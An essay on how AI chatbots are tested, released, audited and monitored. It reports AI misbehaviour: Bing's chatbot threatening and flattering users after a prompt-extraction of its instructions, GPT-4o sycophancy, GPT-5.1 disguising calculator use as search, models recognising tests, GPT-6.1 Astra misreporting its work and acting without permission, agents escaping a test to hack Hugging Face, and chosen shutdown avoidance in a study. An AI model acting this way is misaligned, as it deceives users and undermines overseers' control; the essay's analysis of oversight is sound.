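Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got Bing's chatbot to print what looked like its confidential instructions, including its internal code name, Sydney. He posted a screenshot on Twitter and five days later asked the chatbot what it knew about him. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, the reply listed his public details correctly and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The chatbot also sent Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, messages threatening to blackmail, hack and ruin him, which then disappeared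 from the screen.

Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, received messages from Microsoft's Bing chatbot that insulted his appearance and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin (WHYY, *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*, 2023). The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described the best-known conversation in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The chatbot's messages declared love for him and insisted that he didn't really love his spouse. When he asked for help buying a rake, he got sensible advice, followed by more declarations of love.

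In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft said the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone in chats of 15 or more questions. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. The same post reported that 71% of testers had given the chatbot's answers a thumbs up. Such a figure mostly reflects ordinary searches, so it would be about the same whether or not long chats went wrong.

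On 17 February, the day after Roose's column appeared, Microsoft announced in its next *The new Bing & Edge* post a limit of five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn was one question and its reply. The company soon raised the limit per chat to six turns and then, on 8 March, to ten, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). By the end of March it was 20, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Such a cap keeps users away from the inputs that cause trouble without repairing the model. It was quick to introduce, but it also stopped people who had good reasons for a long chat.

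Microsoft was fairly open about what its tests had missed. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected people to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal, and that there had been a handful of bad cases among a million testers. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab", according to Fortune (2023).

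Scott's claim is hard to accept. Long chats weren't especially rare. In Microsoft's own data, about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages, so a representative sample of 1,000 chats would have contained about ten. A tester could also have found the problem by chatting for an hour.

Microsoft had also received a warning. In a Microsoft forum thread from 23 November 2022, a user in India complained about rude replies from a Bing chatbot (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). Another user asked Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely, but the customer service representative seemed not to know what product they meant (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services, tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative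 feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

The Indian trial used earlier models, so the complaints did not prove that the 2023 version would behave the same way. Microsoft did not foresee Bing's behaviour, but it could have, because the complaints gave it a reason to check.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, acknowledged to NPR that a company trying to anticipate every kind of interaction might take so long that a competitor would undercut it. He still thought Microsoft had released the chatbot irresponsibly, given how many people it would reach. Microsoft had limited the preview to selected testers, a form of staged release, but this only partly addressed the problem.

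### Replaying real conversations

If invented prompts don't resemble real use, a developer can test a new model on past conversations instead. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, which OpenAI can then check by grading real conversations the same way.

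The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations with the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving users about tools. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their method after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

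Replaying correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 banned-content categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, about as well as tossing a coin. The replay forecasts were also fairly close to the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that they were off by a median factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7.

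The results look weaker when compared with simply assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replaying gave a closer estimate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall on the researchers' main statistical measure. It did better where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the closer estimate in 8 of 11 categories. These categories matter most, but a company deciding on a release doesn't know in advance which ones they will be.

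Replaying earlier conversations can also miss rare behaviour. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, behaviour just below that limit would still occur almost 500 times. The method also needs earlier conversations that resemble future ones, which a company with an entirely new kind of product lacks. Microsoft might have been able to use chats from its Indian trial, but only if enough people there had talked to the chatbot at length.

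Testing is harder for outsiders because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. Tests using WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would behave better about 64% of the time. This is better than guessing and gives independent testers a starting point, but it would be a weak basis for overruling a developer with better data.

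### Properties nobody measured

A realistic test conversation reveals a problem only if testers check the replies for it. Parakhin's account of the Bing tests suggests that Microsoft was checking for other problems. A reader's comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes a fuller version of his statement, which describes the team as "focusing on accuracy, RAI [responsible AI] issues, security". Microsoft (2023) also said that before release it had used state-of-the-art methods to identify and measure potential harms. Both accounts may be true, since a test of accuracy or security would not necessarily flag a declaration of love.

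OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that its researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. They later found that an automated search for unfamiliar misbehaviour in replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is one fairly common behaviour found in hindsight, so it doesn't show how many less obvious ones such a search would miss.

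Failing to measure something as basic as the error rate can do great damage. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes a 2014 British immigration rule that required some foreigners to pass an English test. Voice recognition software checked for cheating, but the government did not understand how often the software was wrong, and poorly trained staff reviewed the recordings it flagged. Britain cancelled thousands of visas and deported people in error.

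With general-purpose models, even listing the questions to test is hard, because a model's particular abilities are harder to predict than its overall performance, as *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) explains. Developers can predict overall performance quite accurately because the model's average error in predicting text, known as the loss, falls along a smooth curve as they increase the size of the model, the training data and the computing power together. Particular abilities don't follow such a smooth curve. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is much easier to predict than any one day.

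Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, but accuracy rose to 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Anyone who had tested only the smaller versions would have concluded that GPT-3 could not add three-digit numbers.

The sudden jump in addition may come from steady improvement on individual digits, because a sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. On sums with four-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right half the time will get about 6% of sums right, while one that gets each digit right 95% of the time will get about 81% right. This is only partly reassuring for someone preparing a release, because they would have to know which underlying skill to track, and users experience the complete behaviour rather than just the underlying skill.

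Ganguli and colleagues also point out that an ability may stay hidden until someone types an input that calls for it. AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, used a version of GPT-3 trained further for role-playing. Players found that with the right inputs they could make it discuss any topic, so a product that looked narrow had the full range of GPT-3's abilities. In a March 2023 remark that Willison collected, Jack Clark, one of the paper's authors, likewise wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do when they released it.

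### Changes around the model

Even a thorough test applies only to the combination of model, system prompt, tools and data that the company tested.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. Using these prompts, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between two actions, one of which was bad, such as increasing its own power or avoiding being shut down. From a sample of up to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the bad choice would be under the worst prompt in a much larger set. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. The multiple-choice questions were artificial, so a model might act differently when doing real work.

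In OpenAI's replays, which provide evidence from a product in use, rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's time in service than between successive models. Users' habits may explain some of this, but OpenAI was also updating system prompts and making other adjustments at the time, and the researchers could not separate the effects.

Their largest error for GPT-5.4 also came mainly from the model's surroundings. They forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through the test system, which kept the users' messages and the model the same as in the real product. Most of the gap remained, so the test system was responsible for it. Without such mismatches, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect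 that the test system generated replies differently from the real product, and say they have since corrected this.

Agents make the problem harder because a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of files and websites at that moment. Giving an untested agent access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses in a study based on 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. That model could use the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to online services.

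A third model then compared a real session with an imitation and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. With everything available, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that the imitation looks real to a particular model, but it doesn't prove that forecasts of an agent's behaviour will be accurate, especially if a new agent uses its tools in ways that no earlier session contains.

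A model can also become less accurate without the company changing anything, because people's behaviour and the environment change and its data goes out of date. MITRE calls this model drift. No test before release can rule it out, so the company also has to monitor the product in use.

### Models that recognise a test

All the problems described so far could affect even a product that cannot tell a test from real use. Many current models can tell the difference to some extent. Here, a model "recognises" a test if it can classify a conversation as a test, or if its written reasoning mentions one. This does not necessarily imply awareness in the ordinary sense.

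Tests are often easy to spot, since many look like exam questions or ask for a file with a telltale name. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own sessions, it classified 99–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of replayed ones.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. The reasoning that models write before they answer gives more worrying evidence. In tests of whether a model would deceive or cheat, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned being tested for good behaviour in 1–27% of cases, depending on the test, compared with about 0.02% in real use. Graders were also more likely to judge that such thoughts had affected the model's decisions in these tests than in replayed conversations.

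If a model behaves well partly because it has recognised a test, its results will make it look safer than it is. Running more tests of the same kind helps to find rare behaviours, but it won't correct this error, because every test may contain the same clues. Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues, but it can't test situations that never came up in them. Testers usually have to invent the rare and dangerous situations, which makes those more likely to look like tests. Researchers also rely on the model's written reasoning to see whether recognising a test affected its behaviour, and a future model might leave out the important steps.

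## Deciding when a product may be released

Tests always leave some doubt, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. A drug company must persuade a regulator before it sells a new medicine, but a chatbot's developer usually has to persuade only its own managers.

### How a company decides

OpenAI has described its procedure in unusual detail, because one of its releases went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an updated ChatGPT model at that time went through four kinds of check:

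- offline evaluations, which ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its maths, coding, conversation and personality
- expert testing, in which experienced staff talked to the model and judged whether it behaved as OpenAI intended
- safety evaluations, which looked mostly for dangerous help to malicious users, but also at replies on subjects such as suicide and health
- A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared the two versions using ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use

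For its most capable models, OpenAI added red-teaming and tests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

These checks had unequal power. A bad result in the main safety evaluations could block a launch. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), but used the results mostly to track progress. Expert testers could raise doubts, but managers could overrule them. In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the person or committee with final authority, and an investigator would ask about that early on.

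It is better to decide who can veto a release before the test results come in. Once a product has a launch date and some good results, a tester with a vague worry will find it hard to stop the release.

An A/B test can also be the first step of a staged release. Because the product runs on the company's servers, software can assign, say, 1% of accounts at random to the new version. The company compares those accounts with the rest and raises the share to 10% and then 100% if nothing looks wrong. If it finds a problem, it switches the accounts back. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer for a preview, as Bing's first testers did, tend to be more enthusiastic than ordinary users and may use the product differently.

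Staging by account doesn't work for models that people download. OpenAI instead staged the 2019 release of GPT-2, an early language model, by size, publishing four versions from smallest to largest between February and November. It could have stopped at any step but could not have taken back the versions it had already published.

A company that releases a product in stages needs to decide in advance what it will measure, how long it will wait and what result would make it stop, because otherwise the stages only slow the release down.

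### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it over the following year. It began rolling out one of them on 24 April 2025 and had released it to all users by the next day, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

The updated model was sycophantic, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It flattered users. More seriously, OpenAI said that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and acknowledged that this could endanger their mental health.

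The cause was how OpenAI combined its reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. OpenAI uses several, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply, and gives each a weight. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past chats, and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

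Two changes to a product can each pass a test separately but fail when combined. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 from the primary signal and a flattering one gets 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 4 and 9. If user ratings make up 15% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.4 to 6.45. If they make up 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8. Starting from zero, one change that added 15 percentage points to the weight of user ratings would pass, but two such changes together would fail.

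The A/B tests looked good for related reasons. People rate a reply soon after reading it, when praise for a bad plan is still pleasant and the plan hasn't yet gone wrong. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, gives this focus on short-term feedback as the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so the measure was not independent of the training.

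Averages also hide rare harm. If a new version raises the share of approving ratings from 70% to 72% but gives dangerous encouragement to one user in 1,000, it still scores well above the old version. Even if all of those users switched from approving to objecting, the average would drop by only a tenth of a percentage point.

Several of the expert testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. Its release process had no test for sycophancy and did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance.

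OpenAI had good figures for the update, but a few expert testers were uneasy about it. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable at the time, since testers' doubts about tone must often turn out not to matter. OpenAI presents it as a choice between releasing the update and withholding it, but it could also have delayed the release for a few days to find out what the testers were reacting to.

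The rollout was also too quick to serve as a staged release. It reached everyone in about a day, but OpenAI needed two more days of monitoring to see that the behaviour was wrong. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

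Users were therefore exposed for up to five days. OpenAI withdrew the update faster than companies withdraw most defective products, but only because it had kept a working earlier version. The rollback also discarded whatever the update had improved, and it could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

Afterwards OpenAI announced new rules for releases:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only testers' judgement and the A/B tests look good.
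- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- In some cases, volunteers will try a version before launch and comment on it.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one, because it expected users to notice little difference.

The change to what can block a launch matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong. However, OpenAI made these rules for itself, and it alone judges whether it follows them.

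OpenAI deserves some credit for the second account. Willison (2025), who had called the first "relatively thin", compared the second to a good engineering report on a service outage. OpenAI had left the testers' doubts out of the first account, so a reader would have concluded that the company had no warning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). The new model gave up less readily on difficult tasks. But it had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to press on without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

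Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up when it met an obstacle. An agent that asks permission before every step is safe but hardly worth using, so a developer cannot train for as much caution as possible.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad results on deception, even though customers would have welcomed the improvement it offered. With GPT-4o, good average results had outweighed a concern that nobody had measured. The Astra decision was consistent with the 2025 rules, which made deception a reason to block a launch, but this doesn't prove that the rules caused it. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure at the time because its agents had broken out of a test in July and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom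 arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) recalls.

The case also provides little evidence about behaviour that nobody thinks to measure. OpenAI's tests covered deception and unauthorised action, and detected both. In April 2025, the company had no sycophancy test that could have revealed a problem.

### What a small first stage can find

Suppose again that a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million goes badly wrong. If only 1% of the conversations use the new version, about one bad case occurs each day. Most users never report a bad experience. If one case in 50 is reported, the company would have to wait about 150 days for a 95% chance of receiving at least one report.

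| Share of conversations using the new version | Bad cases a day | Days for a 95% chance of one report | Bad cases by then | Further cases if the company takes three days to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 150 | 150 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 15 | 150 | 30 |
| 100% | 100 | 1.5 | 150 | 300 |

The number of bad cases before a report arrives is the same in every row. If users' reports are the only way to discover a rare behaviour, a small first stage leads to the same amount of harm before the discovery, spread over a longer period. It reduces harm only after the discovery, because fewer people are using the faulty version while the company works out what to do.

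Better detection helps much more. If the company had a program that recognised half of the bad cases, a 1% stage would have a 95% chance of revealing the behaviour within six days, after about six cases.

Even when a report arrives, somebody has to recognise its importance. If one conversation in 10,000 draws a complaint for ordinary reasons, the 1% stage produces about 100 complaints a day, and chance will often move that number up or down by ten. One extra complaint every 50 days would not noticeably change the total.

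Staging works well for problems that are common, quick to appear and easy to measure, such as crashes or a sudden rise in refusals. Sycophancy was common enough to find in a small test, but OpenAI was not looking for it. Slow harms are even harder to detect. The higher rate of heart attacks among Vioxx patients emerged only after 18 months, and emotional dependence on a chatbot might also take months to develop. A company can watch for slow effects by keeping a random group of users on the old version long after everyone else has moved to the new one, but that group then misses any improvements.

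### The case for permission

Some people think that a company should not make this decision alone. Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, argued in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) that certain algorithms should need a government agency's approval before sale, as medicines need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2023, Gary Marcus similarly proposed to the US Senate that any AI product should undergo a safety review before it reaches a very large number of people.

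The history of thalidomide best supports the argument for giving release decisions to an independent reviewer. In 1960, an American company applied to sell this sedative, which was already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence too weak. Doctors did not recognise that it caused severe birth defects until late 1961, after thousands of affected babies had been born in other countries. Kelsey could block the drug without predicting this harm because she had the authority to insist on better evidence and no stake in the launch.

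OpenAI's expert testers were in a similar position in April 2025 but lacked that authority. The company had good user ratings, and an outside approver might have taken the testers' unease more seriously than it did.

Approval also eases the competitive pressure that Arvind Narayanan described in the case of Bing. If every company has to meet the same standard before release, none gains much by skipping the tests.

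### The case against permission

OpenAI favours releasing products gradually and learning from how people use them. The strongest evidence for this approach is that people keep finding new uses for the products. In its second account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI observed that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Someone testing GPT-4o for approval in early 2024 would therefore have tested it partly for the wrong uses. OpenAI also concluded that real use helps reveal subtle problems, such as changes in tone, that its tests miss.

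This argument is persuasive for ordinary errors that a company can correct, but less so when an error injures someone, because the users are then test subjects who did not consent.

Others go further and would let companies release a product unless someone shows that it does serious harm. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, defended this approach in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). The Los Angeles Times describes President Trump's attitude to regulating AI companies as laissez-faire. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, once leaned toward this approach too. In 2024 he vetoed a prominent AI bill because, CalMatters reported, he thought it would curtail innovation.

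The best argument made by opponents of required approval before release is that delay can also do harm. Newspapers write about the people hurt by a product that officials approved, but hardly anyone knows who would have been helped by a product that officials held back. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. Large companies can also get through a long approval process more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to restrain the largest developers may protect them from competition.

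A rule that applies only after harm is proven relies on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the product. Hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model for years before outside researchers published its error rates. Such a rule also gives companies little reason to collect proof of harm.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) take a position between these views. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and acting too late may leave people exposed to serious risks. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices but making them disclose the evidence, and giving governments the means to check it. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its release.

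### What an approver could detect

Like any other tester, an approver can miss rare behaviour, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The approver also usually lacks access to the developer's private conversations.

An approver can ask why a test is missing. In April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. An outsider could have compared that document with the list of tests in an afternoon, without access to the model, and seen that none of the tests checked for sycophancy. An approver could also have asked Microsoft for the complaints from Bing's trial in India.

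Outsiders can also attack a product in ways its maker has not blocked. In 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the safeguards of all four chatbots they tested, each in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* notes that they ran too few trials to compare the products.

Updates are harder to handle than first releases. GPT-4o had five major updates in about a year, whereas the FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug in roughly ten months. Putting every update through a review like the FDA's would have kept almost all of them from users, including those that fixed problems. One solution is to approve a plan for future changes along with the product, which the FDA already permits for medical devices that use AI. The maker states what it may change and how it will test each change, and it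 needs new approval only if it goes beyond the plan. This suits a device with a single purpose, but such a plan would be hard to write for a chatbot's personality.

Approval therefore seems most useful for products with a narrow purpose, serious consequences and an agreed measure of success. The sepsis model had all three, so an approver could have found its weaknesses before hundreds of hospitals adopted it. For a general chatbot, an approver could check for known dangers and missing tests, but the product could still behave unexpectedly after approval. If the public took approval as a guarantee that it wouldn't, people might become less careful.

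### Audits and the choice of auditor

A government can require or encourage independent audits instead of deciding on each release itself. An auditor examines a company's tests, runs additional ones and reports the results. Whether a bad report stops the release depends on the applicable rules.

The argument for audits is that companies otherwise judge themselves. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations run by companies or by outside evaluators the companies choose. According to MLex (2026), policymakers increasingly dislike this arrangement because AI companies have been surprised by their own agents.

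A conflict of interest remains when a company chooses its own outside evaluator. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. The article also reports a proposed remedy, in which state officials would assign auditors to companies.

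Good evidence for this remedy comes from another field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

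AI auditing would probably benefit from the same changes, but its results are harder to recheck than chimney measurements because competent evaluators may disagree about what counts as deception. There are also few qualified people, and they move between AI companies and the organizations that scrutinize them. For example, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped write *Trust but Verify* at the Carnegie Endowment and had joined Anthropic by the time it appeared, though nothing suggests that this affected the report.

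OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four outside organisations will get deep access to its models, source code, training data and staff:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training that rewards good results.
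- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training.

Transluce's task is the most relevant to what went wrong with GPT-4o, because a test was missing in that case. The evaluators have much better access than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI expects public reports to follow. But OpenAI chose the evaluators, and ITPro does not report that they have any power to delay a release.

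### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to a general rule on checks before release. Its AI Act requires the maker of a "high-risk" system, such as software for selecting job applicants or marking exams, to complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. The maker must show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that it planned and assessed at the outset don't count as substantial.

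For most high-risk uses, the maker carries out this assessment itself. Independent bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but don't need permission to release them.

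These high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

American states have mostly required disclosure. California's Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each model they release. The law doesn't set specific standards for those documents, according to a California Assembly analysis. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but its supporters removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to another Assembly analysis. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar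 laws, and Illinois's also requires audits.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Senate Bill 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI models, while Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to the CalMatters bill tracker, a June 2026 version of SB 813 gave the state until 1 January 2028 to begin selecting and regulating the verifiers. Newsom has since ordered agencies to move faster. The two laws establish who is fit to check a model, a necessary first step, but leave open whether a developer must have its model checked.

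Another proposal would require companies to give notice but not to wait for approval. The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) summarises a proposed ballot measure under which developers would submit safety plans to a new seven-member commission and notify it before expanding a system's capabilities.

The federal government relies on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it, though OpenAI cited it when announcing its four evaluators. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking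 shape behind closed doors* that the government has also been developing a process for advanced models, but has kept most of the details of that process confidential. This secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the process works, though it may be necessary for some security tests.

### California's proposals of November 2026

On 18 November 2026, Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report from his administration that proposes making independent checks compulsory. Gillian Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on it. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which she wrote with Jack Clark, argues that governments should set the goals of AI regulation and license private organisations to do the detailed work. The report follows a similar plan.

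Under California's proposals, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and developers would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the standards as applying to all AI companies, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as duties for major developers.

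Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures. They would need sufficient access to the models and would have to give regulators their findings unredacted. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. Other proposals cover emergency shutdowns, faster incident reports and limits on using AI to develop more powerful AI.

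These measures address several of the objections to company-run audits. They make testing compulsory, but the governor's summary includes no requirement that a verifier consent to each release, so they are less strict than the system for medicines.

Their main limitation is that the report deals only with catastrophic risk. According to CalMatters, current state law sets the threshold at a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. Tay, the sepsis model and the GPT-4o update would all fall far below it. The report's coauthors reply that once California has qualified auditors for catastrophic risks, it will be easier to have models checked for other harms. That is plausible, because the rules on access and independence would carry over. But the tests would not, and someone who is good at testing whether a model can help build a weapon may not know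 how to recognise emotional dependence.

Anthropic said the report was encouraging on independent evaluation. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, had already reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits while lawmakers were still learning the pitfalls.

None of the proposals is law. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week so that agencies could prepare for legislation that had not yet passed. He said four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the report. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) mentions two recent proposals, Senator Jerry McNerney's for safety standards and mandatory evaluations and Senator Josh Becker's to regulate the pace of AI development.

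The legislature is unlikely to act before January 2027. The legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new session opens on 7 December for about two hours, then breaks until 4 January, the day Xavier Becerra succeeds Newsom. Becerra has called the report a starting point and promised to move quickly on standards and independent verification. Until a bill passes, a developer in California can still release a model that no outside organisation has tested.

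## Watching a product in use

Some behaviour appears only once many people use a product, whatever checks it passed before release. Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection of evidence about how a product behaves in use. A company can do much of this with its own records, but several of the failures described so far were discovered by people outside the company.

### Who notices, and how quickly

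| Channel | What it tends to catch | What it tends to miss | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaints | Obvious faults that annoy the user | Harm that users enjoy or don't recognise, and harm to third parties | Days for common faults, months for rare ones |
| Automatic classifiers | Kinds of harm the company has already defined | New kinds of harm, and effects outside the conversation | Seconds to hours |
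| Human review of samples | Common problems that nobody had defined | Rare problems | Days to weeks |
| Outside researchers | Errors that show up only against independent records | Anything for which they can't get data | Months to years |
| Journalists | Striking individual cases | Harm visible only in statistics | Days to months |
| Regulators | Problems recorded in companies' private documents | Products outside their powers | Months to years |

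The speeds are rough, since a common fault comes to light sooner than a rare one through any channel.

A complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and the early complaints about Bing from India apparently did not. Complaints are also a poor way to detect flattery, because people seldom object to it. A job applicant rejected by software may have nowhere to complain.

A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores each conversation for particular kinds of harm and flags those above a threshold. It can quickly score every conversation, but a classifier for dangerous medical advice will not flag a model that uses its web browser as a calculator. Classifiers can also miss danger that builds gradually. OpenAI has been working on conversations about self-harm or harming others in which the signs are spread over several messages, each of which may look ordinary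 on its own.

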